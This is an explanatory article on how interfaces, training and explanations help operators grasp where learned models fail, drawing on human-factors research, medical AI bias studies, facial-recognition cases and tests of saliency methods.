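# Interfaces and training that help operators understand what a learned model can and cannot do

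## What must an operator understand about a learned system, and why is it hard?

Many machines now contain a learned component, whose behaviour the developers fitted to data instead of writing as rules. Driver assistance, diagnostic software, target recognition and language models all depend on such components. The operator is the person who uses or supervises the machine at work and can accept, correct or stop it. To decide when to follow the machine, operators need to know something of what it can and cannot do. Psychologists and engineers studied this problem in control rooms and cockpits long before machine learning reached either, and much of the vocabulary comes from that work.

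Suppose an emergency nurse uses software that labels wrist X-rays "fracture" or "no fracture". A nine-year-old comes in after a fall, the software outputs "no fracture", and the nurse sends the child home with a broken wrist. The developers had fitted the model almost entirely to images of adults, and this break runs along the growth plate, a band of cartilage near the end of the bone that adults no longer have. The software had not malfunctioned, and the label had the same colour and wording as on several hundred adult wrists that it had classified correctly. The nurse needed to know that the software is unreliable on children, but somebody has to discover this before anyone can tell her.

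### Written limits and learned limits

Suppose a boiler alarm sounds when the pressure passes 12 bar. Anyone can read its specification to find this threshold and see that the alarm does not respond to temperature. Programs contain mistakes, and *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial process control, listed designers' errors as a possible major source of operating problems. But an engineer can compare the alarm's behaviour with the written rule and recognise any departure as a fault.

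The wrist software has no such rule. Its developers collected images that doctors had labelled, chose a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, and ran a procedure that changed those values until the outputs agreed with most of the labels. They specified the result they wanted but not how the function should reach it. Its competence therefore depends on the data, including any gaps and biases. The software missed the fracture while running exactly as programmed. Another supplier's software, with the same description and the same average accuracy, might read children's wrists well and fail on old people with brittle bones.

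*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for UNIDIR, the United Nations institute for disarmament research, draws a related distinction between "automation", which behaves predictably, and "autonomy", which behaves less predictably. Puscas notes that the end user often cannot see the difference. Most of the available research concerns predictable systems. Its findings apply to learned components when the problem comes from the operator's role, such as supervising something that nearly always works, but they apply less well when the remedy was to explain the machine's rules.

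### Why nobody can read the limits off the model

A model's decision function is the mapping from inputs to outputs that it has learned. A model is opaque when people cannot tell from its parameters, the values that training adjusted, why it gives an output or where it will fail. Even a developer who has the complete model file and can compute every output exactly faces this problem, so opacity has little to do with secrecy.

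The software receives an X-ray as a grid of perhaps a million brightness values. The model multiplies these by parameters, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums, and repeats these steps on the results through many layers. The last layer produces a single score, and the label depends on whether that score exceeds a threshold. Large models have millions or billions of parameters, and in general no single parameter represents "growth plate" or "child". Many parameters together determine how such a feature affects the score, and each of them also affects the score for quite different images. An operator who read through the parameters would therefore not find a rule written in words.

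The same arithmetic explains how a model can treat two similar inputs differently. In the simplest case, the score is a weighted sum of a million brightness values, each between 0 and 1, with weights of size 0.01, half of them positive and half negative. A change of 0.001 in every brightness value is far too small for a person to see. If each change has the same sign as its weight, the effects add up and the score moves by 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 10, which may be more than enough to cross the threshold. If the changes go in random directions, they mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.01. So two images that look identical to the nurse can receive opposite labels, even if the model seems stable when tested with random noise. A new scanner or a different method of image compression alters pixels in a systematic pattern, and its effect may lie anywhere between 0.01 and 10.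 People ordinarily expect a colleague who handled a similar case last week to handle this one. That kind of prediction is less reliable with a learned model, because cases that seem alike to the operator may get different results from the model.

Developers find a model's limits by testing it, but tests can miss some of them. Suppose developers test the wrist model on 1,000 images kept out of training, ten of which show children, and the model errs on half the children and 5% of the adults. Its overall accuracy is about 94.5%, compared with 95% on adults alone. Developers would notice the difference only if they sorted the results by age, which requires them to suspect that age matters. Rarer cases may not appear in the test at all. If a kind of injury occurs in one case in a thousand, a random test of 1,000 images has more than a one-in-three chance of containing no example of it.

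Puscas reports that systems which keep learning during use pose a further obstacle, because their internal changes are often hard for even their developers to understand and because they may learn differently in the field than in training. Products that stay fixed after release avoid this problem, and their test results remain informative as long as the inputs resemble those in the test. When inputs differ from the training data, which engineers call distribution shift, those results can mislead.

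In *Trust in Automation*, a widely used review of why people do or do not rely on machines, Lee and See (2004) distinguished trustworthy automation, which performs efficiently and reliably, from "trustable" automation, whose capabilities people can grasp. High performance sometimes requires algorithms that are very hard to understand, so they suggested that a simpler, less capable machine might be the better choice in some circumstances, though they said this needed investigation.

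### What the operator needs to know

The nurse has no use for the million weights. What she needs is closer to what she would want to know about a new colleague on the night shift:

- What question the output answers. "No fracture" may mean only that the image resembles those that doctors labelled as free of fractures, which leaves torn ligaments out of account.
- The operating conditions, that is, the circumstances for which the developers designed and tested the system. Here these might be adult patients, two standard views and certain makes of scanner.
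- The error regions, meaning describable sets of inputs on which the model fails more often than elsewhere. Some lie outside the operating conditions, as the children do. Others lie inside them, for example wrists in plaster.
- The signs of failure that she can see at the time, such as a badly cropped image, or an output that contradicts what she finds when she presses on the bone.
- Who does what: who checks the image quality, whose judgement prevails in a disagreement, and whether a radiologist will look at the picture again in the morning.

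According to Puscas, operators need to understand the whole system, including the limits of what it can do and how functions are divided between person and machine. She cites preliminary studies of automated driving that found a vulnerable area between partial and high automation, where drivers crash because they believe the car is doing more than it is. Misunderstanding of a system's real capabilities also contributed to the Patriot missile incidents of 2003.

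Lee and See sorted the information that supports trust into three kinds: purpose (why the designers built the machine), process (how it works) and performance (what it has achieved so far). For the reasons above, there is little information about a learned component's process, so trust must rest more on the other two. Lee and See advise showing how past performance depends on the situation and training people in how situations affect capability, which comes very close to requiring that operators learn the error regions. Whether developers supply this information depends partly on habit. One expert whom Puscas interviewed said that engineers tend to highlight where a system works best and find it difficult to be open about its weaknesses.

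### Interface and training

Operators can get this knowledge from the interface while they use the system, or from training beforehand. The interface is the hardware and software through which a person monitors, adjusts and overrides the machine. Puscas wrote about weapons, but her general argument also applies to the wrist software. An interface gives people control only if it is usable, meaning that it lets them achieve their goals, and if they have been adequately trained to use it. Both conditions become harder to meet as machines take on more functions and more of those functions are learned.

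Three requirements from research on human–robot teamwork apply here. Observability means that the operator can see the state of the system, predictability that she can understand how it behaves, and directability that she can influence it. The nurse's screen is adequate for observability and directability, since it shows an output and has a button for overruling it. It provides almost nothing for predictability, because the nurse could not have guessed from the label alone that the next child would be a problem.

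In 2019, government experts discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations listed "readily understandable" interfaces among possible safeguards. Puscas warns against reading this phrase as a call for simplicity. Many specialists in cognitive engineering hold that a simple display hides a system's complexity from the user without reducing it. Puscas says operators must build a good mental model of the system before they use it, including its scope of behaviour and how it is likely to change over time. Without training, operators can make little use of the right to intervene. Matthew Johnson, one of her interviewees, called a system that nobody is able to override "fully autonomous by neglect".

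Puscas's study synthesizes the literature and interviews with eight experts. It makes a good case that interface and training depend on each other, but it contains no experiment, and only trials can show how much either one improves an operator's decisions.

Training is also limited because, as Bainbridge wrote, "No one can be taught about unknown properties of the system". She was thinking of faults in chemical plants that nobody had yet experienced. Likewise, no course can cover an error region that the developers have not found. She proposed teaching operators general strategies instead of specific responses, and having them practise solving problems with the information they do have. She doubted that classroom instruction would do much by itself, because this kind of knowledge develops through use and through feedback on whether it worked. The nurse may not get that feedback, because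 if the child's parents go to another hospital the next day, she never learns that the output was wrong.

The most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, which Bainbridge called perhaps the final irony. Operators learn daily by handling frequent alarms, so those whose plant rarely needs them lack practice when it does. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends her notion of irony, a solution that enlarges the problem it should reduce, from automation to its usual remedies of training, procedures and design. Bainbridge had already given an example of this: plants train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence that the instructions lack.

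### Mental models, bias and reliance

A mental model is the operator's picture of how the system behaves, which she uses to predict it. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), who trace the idea to Muir (1987), treat forming an accurate mental model as the first stage in developing trust. Bainbridge had described something similar in experienced plant operators, who kept in mind the results of predictions and decisions about the process and hardly any raw readings. This picture took time to build, so operators might spend 15 to 30 minutes in the control room before taking over a shift. A mental model can be incomplete and still useful. The nurse's model would have been good enough if it had included the one fact about children.

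Bainbridge also explained why watching a machine is a poor substitute for understanding it. Laboratory studies of vigilance showed that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Operators are also asked to check the work of an automatic controller that was installed because it does the job better than they do. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task", since a person whose judgement was not good enough to make the decisions has no clear grounds for choosing which of them to accept. The task is a little less hopeless for the nurse than for someone facing a controller that follows fixed rules at high speed, because she can feel the wrist and ask where it hurts, while the model has only the picture. When a person has information that the machine lacks, their disagreement with it is some evidence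 that it has made a mistake.

People do not always use it. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine did not flag. The nurse would show this bias if she felt the break under her fingers but sent the child home on the machine's suggestion, or if she never examined the wrist because she saw no warning. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, links the bias to harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths.

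Parasuraman and Riley introduced the terms use, misuse, disuse and abuse in 1997 to describe how people deal with automation. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead to failures of monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of a machine that could have helped, and is commonly caused by false alarms. These often arise because designers ignore how rare the condition is. If one patient in 1,000 has a disease, and a detector catches it but also gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people, then about 50 of every 51 alarms are false, and staff have good reason to stop listening. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate what they can without regard for human performance, leaving operators with whatever tasks remain.

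Lee and See added a distinction between trust, which is the attitude that a machine will help one reach a goal in an uncertain situation, and reliance, which is a behaviour. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it, since an operator may trust a machine and have no time to switch it on. They illustrated misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because the crew did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned. Their example of disuse was paper mills where operators rejected automatic controllers. They argued that designers should aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust.

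They judged appropriateness partly by calibration, the match between a person's trust and the machine's capability. (In machine learning, calibration usually means something narrower, the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right.) They also considered specificity, the degree to which trust follows differences between the machine's functions or changes from moment to moment. An operator whose trust has low specificity trusts everything the machine does to the same degree.

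### Counting reliance case by case

Lee and See treated reliance, for simplicity, as switching a machine on or off. When a model gives a separate output for each case, researchers can measure reliance output by output. Overreliance is accepting a wrong output, and its rate is the share of wrong outputs that the operator accepts. Underreliance is rejecting a right output, and its rate is the share of right outputs that the operator rejects. Appropriate reliance means accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones. These rates don't show why an operator accepted or rejected an output. A nurse who accepts a wrong output may be showing automation bias, or all the evidence available to her may have supported it.

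Suppose that the wrist model is right on 85 of 100 cases. With only two possible labels, every rejection reverses the output.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (85 cases) | 80, final answer right | 5, final answer wrong |
| Model wrong (15 cases) | 12, final answer wrong | 3, final answer right |

The nurse accepts 12 of the model's 15 wrong outputs, so overreliance is 80%. She rejects 5 of its 85 correct outputs, so underreliance is about 6%. The pair gets 80 + 3 = 83 cases right, two fewer than the model alone, because she rejects five correct outputs and only three wrong ones. She still has some ability to tell good outputs from bad, since someone who accepted 92 outputs at random, as many as she did, would get about 79 cases right on average.

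In general, let *a* be the model's accuracy, *o* the rate of overreliance and *u* the rate of underreliance. The pair's accuracy is *a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*), which exceeds the model's only if (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*) is greater than *a* × *u*. The operator must therefore correct more cases than she spoils, and in this example she corrects 3 and spoils 5. Outperforming the model gets harder as the model improves. If its accuracy rises to 95% and she still rejects about 6% of right outputs, she spoils between five and six cases in every hundred, so the pair would be less accurate than the model even if she caught all five of its errors. Experiments, and the meta-analyses that pool them, can show how often real pairs fall short in this way.

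A nurse who knows only that the model is right 85% of the time, and has no evidence of her own about a particular output, can do no better than accept every output and be right on 85 of 100 patients. Now suppose 20 of those patients are children, and the model is right on 75 of the 80 adults but only 10 of the 20 children. A nurse who knows this can accept the output for adults and judge the children herself. If she is right on 16 of the children, she and the model together are right on 75 + 16 = 91 patients. The six additional correct cases come from knowing where the model's errors are, and there is no gain if she is right on ten or fewer of the children.

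## How do gaps and bias in the training data affect the operator's decisions?

The wrist software failed on children because its developers had trained it on almost no children's X-rays. A model can also fail on some people when its developers have collected plenty of examples of everyone. The labels may be wrong, measure something other than what the operator cares about, or happen to correlate with an irrelevant detail of the image.

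### How faults in the data become errors

Doctors have long used the Framingham score to estimate a patient's risk of heart disease. According to *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*, a 2025 paper, it predicted well for white people of European descent but overestimated the average risk in some other populations, which were missing from the data used to develop it. SCORE2, which European doctors use for the same purpose, adjusts for differences between four regions of Europe. A regional average can still fit part of the region badly, and Dutch analyses found that SCORE2 performed worse for people of low socioeconomic status and people of non-Dutch origin. The researchers recommended that doctors supplement the score with clinical judgement for these patients. The advice is sensible, but it assumes that a doctor can tell whether the score is too high or too low, and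 by how much.

A group may also be well represented but badly labelled. Training treats every label as correct, so the model reproduces any mistakes in the labels. For example, doctors detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, partly by measuring lactate in the blood. If they order this test less often for some patients, they miss more cases among them, and a model trained on the records will rate those patients as healthier than they are. *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Bias in Burn Care*, a 2026 review, reports that unequal testing can bias sepsis models. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* discusses a study in which Pierson and colleagues avoided a similar problem with knee X-rays. They trained a model on the pain patients reported instead of on radiologists' grading of the damage, and its scores accounted for more of the racial difference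 in pain than the grading did. Ordinary testing does not reveal such faults, because the test labels contain the same mistakes as the training labels.

Training labels can be accurate but measure the wrong thing. US health systems use commercial software to pick out patients who need extra help with complex illnesses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) audited one widely used product, which predicted how much a patient would cost as a proxy for how ill the patient was. Health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those who get extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

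*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) points out that a developer who had compared the product's accuracy by race would have found nothing wrong, because it predicted costs equally well for both groups. The researchers found the fault only when they compared the scores with a separate measure of illness. The audit covered 49,618 patients at a single academic hospital, 6,079 of them Black, and *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* repeats the original caveat that other installations may differ. Staff at that hospital may not have known that a low score could reflect a history of too little treatment.

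Shortcuts are harder to anticipate. A shortcut is a cue that occurs with the right answer in the training data but is unrelated to the reason for it. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from two sources. Signs of pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health, so an image's source was a strong clue to the diagnosis. The source was also easy to detect, as a network trained to identify it was correct for more than 99.9% of images from either one.

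Their figures imply that a model ranking images only by hospital would reach an area under the curve (AUC) of about 0.86, where guessing gives 0.5. The AUC, which they used to measure performance, is the probability that a randomly chosen image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it, with ties counting half. About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, but only about 20% of the others did. Ranking by hospital therefore puts the pneumonia image first in about 73% of such pairs and produces a tie in about 25%.

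Zech and colleagues' model, trained on images from both hospitals, reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. To test whether the hospital clue caused this gap, they built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied the pneumonia rate at each while keeping the overall rate at 5%. When the two hospitals had the same rate, the model did about as well on the Indiana images as on new images from the two hospitals. When one hospital had roughly ten times the rate of the other, the model improved on new images from the two hospitals but not on those from Indiana. This is good evidence that the model used the clue. The size of the loss is less certain, because the Indiana collection contained only 39 images with pneumonia, and performance did not fall significantly in two of the five comparisons between hospitals.

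The move to Indiana was a distribution shift, and it exposed a shortcut that had raised the model's scores in internal tests. A shift can also harm a model that has learned no shortcut. *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) cites a model for CT scans whose accuracy fell from 87.68% to 56.16% on a different dataset. It also warns that when the images of sick and healthy people come from different places, a model can separate them by their source. An unusually high score in internal tests may be a sign of this.

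### What one accuracy figure hides

Suppose a test contains 900 common cases, on which a model is right 95% of the time, and 100 rare ones, on which it is right 70% of the time. The model gets 855 + 70 = 925 cases right, so the manufacturer can truthfully advertise an accuracy of 92.5%. A specialist clinic that sees equal numbers of common and rare cases would get only 82.5% accuracy from the same model.

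Operators seldom discover such a difference on their own. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone had evaluated it independently, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning. When researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, it caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. These rates imply that of about 66 sepsis cases in every 1,000 stays, the model catches 22 and misses 44, while raising about 160 false alarms. A doctor who sees these alerts one patient at a time may notice that many are false, but she has no easy way to count the missed cases because they produce no alert.

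One way developers look for error regions is subgroup testing, which sorts the test results by something already on record, such as age, sex or hospital. It would have caught the problem with the 100 rare cases, but the accuracy estimate would still be rough. With 70 correct out of 100, the true accuracy could be anywhere between about 61% and 79%. Testing combinations of attributes soon leaves too little data for each group. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 combinations, so a test of 1,000 images has less than one image per combination on average.

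Slice discovery looks for errors linked to attributes that nobody recorded. An algorithm groups test cases that the model processes in similar ways and picks out the groups with many errors. A person then looks for what the cases in each group have in common, which in the wrist example might be plaster casts. The method can find only failures that appear in the test data, and some groups cannot be described in a way that helps a nurse. In stress tests, developers alter the inputs, for instance by lowering the contrast or cropping the edge of the image, and check whether the output changes. These tests cover only the changes that somebody thought to try.

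All these methods normally judge the model against the available labels, so the software that predicted costs so well would pass. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a way to check the labels themselves by comparing how well a model can learn different outcomes for each group. It compared total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions as possible targets on a race-balanced sample of 1,024 patients, to find which would introduce the least bias.

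Even a good method reveals little about regions with few test cases and nothing about regions with none. A model that fails on one child in ten still has about a 4% chance of passing a test of 30 children without a mistake (0.9 multiplied by itself 30 times), so a perfect result on 30 children is weak evidence of safety. A test without any children cannot rule out any error rate for them, so an operator who hears that "no problems were found" needs to ask whether the test included children.

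### What a biased model does to the people who use it

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether operators would catch these errors themselves, using models biased on purpose. The study gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were, and for some cases they also saw a model's ratings. According to the magazine *The Hospitalist*, 226 clinicians were randomly assigned to see explanations with the ratings and 231 to see the ratings alone. The explanations were heatmaps marking the parts of the X-ray that influenced the model most.

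On their own, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heatmaps. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, and heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of those, a difference that the trade news site Healthcare Dive reports as not significant. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted low bone density, a sign of age, outside the lungs, but the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

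The study used written cases, whereas clinicians in practice can go back to the patient. The result is still evidence against the idea that a visible sign of bias is enough. To use the heatmap, a clinician had to work out from a coloured patch that bone density was standing in for age, that age was driving the rating, and that the rating was therefore too high for this patient. A plain sentence about patients over 80 would have been easier to use.

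Even a model that is equally accurate for everyone can make the decisions of an operator who uses it more unequal. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024), 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care physicians looked at photographs of skin disease and listed up to three possible diagnoses. They then saw a model's suggestion and could ignore it, add it to their list or put it first. The model named the right disease for 47% of images, with very similar accuracy across skin types. The researchers also made a second version by replacing many of the wrong answers with right ones, to imitate a future system with 84% accuracy.

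Without help, both groups of physicians were about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. With the ordinary model, the accuracy of their leading diagnosis on the eight main diseases rose from 27% to 36% for dermatologists and from 13% to 22% for primary-care physicians. But the gap between light and dark skin grew by five points among primary-care physicians, while the researchers found no significant increase among dermatologists. Groh and colleagues suggest that the model prompts physicians to consider diseases they cannot rule out, and that primary-care physicians know less about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin. It fits this explanation that primary-care physicians who saw mostly or only white patients were seven points less accurate on dark skin. Their experience had a gap similar to those in many medical datasets.

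When their leading diagnosis was correct, dermatologists and primary-care physicians replaced it with a wrong suggestion in fewer than 2% of cases. When none of their own diagnoses was right, dermatologists put the wrong suggestion first in 10% of cases and primary-care physicians in 14%. Button order also affected accuracy, which was 12 points lower for dermatologists and seven points lower for primary-care physicians when the button for putting the suggestion first was at the bottom instead of the top. The physicians worked from one photograph, which made the task harder than a consultation, but they learned the correct answer after each case, which made it much more instructive.

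A biased model may keep influencing operators after they stop using it. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked people to classify made-up tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. Unaided participants found the task easy and made few errors. A simulated AI gave correct advice on 50 of 60 samples and wrong advice on all ten that had 40% dark and 60% light cells. In the first experiment, with 169 students, those who saw the advice misclassified an average of 2.21 of these ten samples, compared with 0.69 for those who did not.

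In the second experiment, with 199 people recruited online, the researchers then switched the AI off. Among people who had used it, the error rate on the affected samples fell from 35% to 18%, while people who had never used it stayed at 5 to 6%. The former users also tended to follow the AI's bias when classifying new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells. In a third experiment, with 197 people, the error rate barely fell after the AI was switched off, from 37% to 33%. Practising alone first did not protect people, as their error rate rose from 7% to 37% when the AI's advice appeared.

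It is not clear how long this lasts, because the unaided phase came straight after the assisted one. Vicente and Matute suggest that people had either learned a new rule from the advice or were slow to start looking carefully again. The change in how people judged the ambiguous samples seems to favour the first explanation. Independent support comes from Glickman and Sharot (2024), who found in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* that people who repeatedly interact with biased AI systems become more biased themselves, across several kinds of task. Withdrawing a faulty product from a hospital may therefore not immediately restore the staff's earlier judgement, and once staff have worked with the product for some time, their unaided opinion may be a poor check on it.

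### Does it help to tell operators about the bias?

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, used the same kind of task to test part of the plausible claim that operators who know about a bias can correct for it. Some participants read how often the AI was wrong or right, others read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes, and others read neither. The table gives participants' error rates on the samples for which the AI's advice was always wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages across two versions of the task.

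| Experiment | What participants read | Errors with the AI | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| | No accuracy information | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 people) | General warning | about 17% | about 14% |
| | No warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| 3 (243 people) | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| | No warning | 35% | 24% |
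| | General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

The third experiment, which repeated the second with an extra control group, was less encouraging than the first two. The warning made almost no difference while people were using the AI, and those who had read it still made about eight times as many errors as people working alone. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced the bias people carried over after using the AI, because the unwarned group differed significantly from people who had never used it and the warned group did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the support for this conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Support for the advice to state error rates instead of accuracy is also weaker than it sounds, because "20% wrong" did better than no information in part of the first experiment, but its advantage over "80%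 correct" was not significant.

In the first experiment, participants who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated its error rate at 22.3% on average. This was closer to the true rate of 16.7% than the other two groups' estimates, yet these participants made the most errors. In the third experiment, more than 80% of those who used the AI said they had noticed mistakes. People can estimate fairly accurately how often an AI is wrong and still follow it when it is wrong. None of the messages named the kind of sample on which the AI failed, so these experiments do not show how well a specific warning would work.

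Warnings can also do harm. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which people who read an explicit warning about bias trusted a model less even though it was fair. If a hospital puts the same notice on every product, staff may reject good advice about patients for whom the model works well and get little protection against bad advice about the others.

Even a specific and accurate warning helps only if the operator can tell that a case belongs to the affected group and either has other evidence or knows how much to correct. A doctor who hears that a model diagnoses pneumonia too often in patients over 80 can see the patient's age on the chart and examine the chest. A care manager who hears that risk scores are too low for Black patients knows the direction of the error but not how many points to add for a particular patient. The developers of the risk score would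 do better to predict illness instead of cost.

Police facial recognition is one case where operators have little independent evidence. The software compares a photograph, often a frame from a security camera, with a database of faces and returns the most similar ones. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published tests of 189 algorithms. When comparing one photograph with another, many wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. Some algorithms from Asian developers showed no such difference between Asian and white faces, which suggests, but does not prove, that the training data were part of the cause.

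In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a shop theft he had not committed. Facial recognition software had matched a frame from the shop's video to his old driving licence photograph. According to The New York Times, the document with the match was labelled in capital letters as an investigative lead only and not probable cause for an arrest. This label does not distinguish one match from another or show how often matches are wrong, and for which groups of people. Detectives then put Williams's photograph in a line-up for a security contractor who had watched the video but had not seen the theft itself, and she picked him out.

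The line-up added little evidence. The software searches for the face that most resembles the one in the video, so when it is wrong it tends to produce an innocent person who looks like the culprit, and a witness who compares the two will probably agree with it. Telling the detectives about unequal error rates would have given them a reason to doubt the match, but to resolve that doubt they would have needed evidence unrelated to Williams's face, such as where he had been that day. Williams sued, and in a 2024 settlement the Detroit police agreed not to arrest people based solely on facial recognition, or on a line-up that directly follows such a search. They also agreed to train officers about the technology's higher rate of misidentifying people of colour. The ban on such arrests does not depend on officers correctly judging how far to trust a match.

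Armed forces publish much less about where their target recognition fails and what they tell operators about it. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the peace research institute SIPRI and the Red Cross, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) point out that the user of an autonomous weapon does not know, when activating it, which specific target it will strike, or exactly when and where. Knowing where the software makes errors is therefore most useful before activation. Two of the three kinds of control they recommend are set in advance: limits on the targets, area and duration of use, and keeping the weapon out of places where there are civilians. The third is supervision by a person who can intervene. A commander who knows that the software mistakes tractors for armoured vehicles can keep the weapon away from farmland, but she has no reason to do so if nobody has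 tested the software on tractors.

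## Do explanations of a model's outputs help operators catch its errors?

Some diagnostic software explains its outputs, for instance with a heatmap over the X-ray or a list of the factors that counted most. These are local explanations, meaning that each concerns a single output. One can show the nurse which parts of this wrist image raised the score for "no fracture", but not that the software is unreliable on children, since that pattern in the model's behaviour appears only over many cases. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, similarly distinguished trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it.

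### How the methods work

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It needs no access to the model's parameters, only the ability to run the model on new inputs. For an image, the procedure is as follows:

1. Divide the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many altered copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
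3. Run the model on every copy and record its score.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more closely the copy resembles the original.
5. Fit a simple model to the recorded scores, usually a weighted sum with one coefficient for each of a few patches, and highlight the patches with the largest coefficients.

Let *f*(*z*) be the model's score for a copy *z*, and *g*(*z*) the weighted sum's estimate of that score. LIME fits the coefficients to minimise the sum, over all copies, of *π*(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))², using no more than a set number of patches. The weight *π*(*z*) is exp(−*D*²/*σ*²), where *D* is the copy's distance from the original and *σ* sets how fast the weight falls with distance.

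Suppose the wrist image has three patches: the shaft of the bone, the growth plate, and a metal letter that the radiographer placed beside the arm. The score for "no fracture" is 0.9 for the whole image, 0.7 without the shaft, 0.5 without the letter and 0.3 without either. Greying out the growth plate never changes the score. The coefficients are then 0.2 for the shaft, 0.4 for the letter and 0 for the growth plate. The nurse has good reason to be suspicious of a model that depends so much on a metal letter. The zero is harder to interpret. The model may ignore the growth plate, or it may respond to breaks there but have detected none, since greying out healthy bone need not change the score.

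Ribeiro and colleagues listed some limits of their method, LIME. If a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", highlighting patches cannot explain the label, because no patch is responsible for it. If the score changes in a complicated way even among slightly altered copies of an input, there may be no weighted sum that fits it well, although LIME can measure and report the fit. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, a 2019 paper, adds that LIME's fitting procedure has its own sources of uncertainty.

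SHAP, a method by Lundberg and Lee, divides the credit for an output among the inputs. It approximates the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. Suppose a model gives the average patient a 10% risk of pneumonia. Knowing only that this patient is old raises the estimate to 15%, knowing only that she has a fever raises it to 20%, and knowing both raises it to 40%. Age adds 5 points if it is added first and 20 if it is added second, so its share is the average, 12.5 points. Fever's share is 17.5 points, and the two shares add up to the 30-point rise. A doctor who sees only the two shares cannot tell that age and fever reinforce each other.

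Saliency maps, which include most heatmaps, colour the parts of an image according to their influence on the score. The simplest kind uses the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when one pixel changes slightly. Example-based explanations show labelled training cases that the model processes similarly to the current one, but the similarity may be medically irrelevant. A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "the risk would be low if the patient were under 80". It can expose a crude rule about age, but usually many changes would alter the output, and the operator sees only one or two.

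All these methods relate the output to the input, the training data or the model's behaviour on altered inputs, but none compares the output with the actual condition of the wrist.

### Does the explanation depend on the model?

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether popular saliency methods reflect what a model has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random values, one layer after another starting at the output, and compared the new maps with the originals. Randomizing the weights removes what the model learned, so a map that reflects that learning should change greatly.

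When the researchers randomised the model's layers, maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed. Maps from plain gradients and ordinary GradCAM did change, so those methods passed the test. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients between a blank input and the real one, gave a mixed result. The signs of its pixel values became scrambled almost immediately, but its map for a picture of a bird still showed the outline after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers.

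In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained models on randomly shuffled labels. These models memorised the training images but did no better than chance on new ones, yet Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits. They compared such heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines without any training. A hospital that chose a product because its heatmaps followed the anatomy neatly might be buying something similar to an edge detector.

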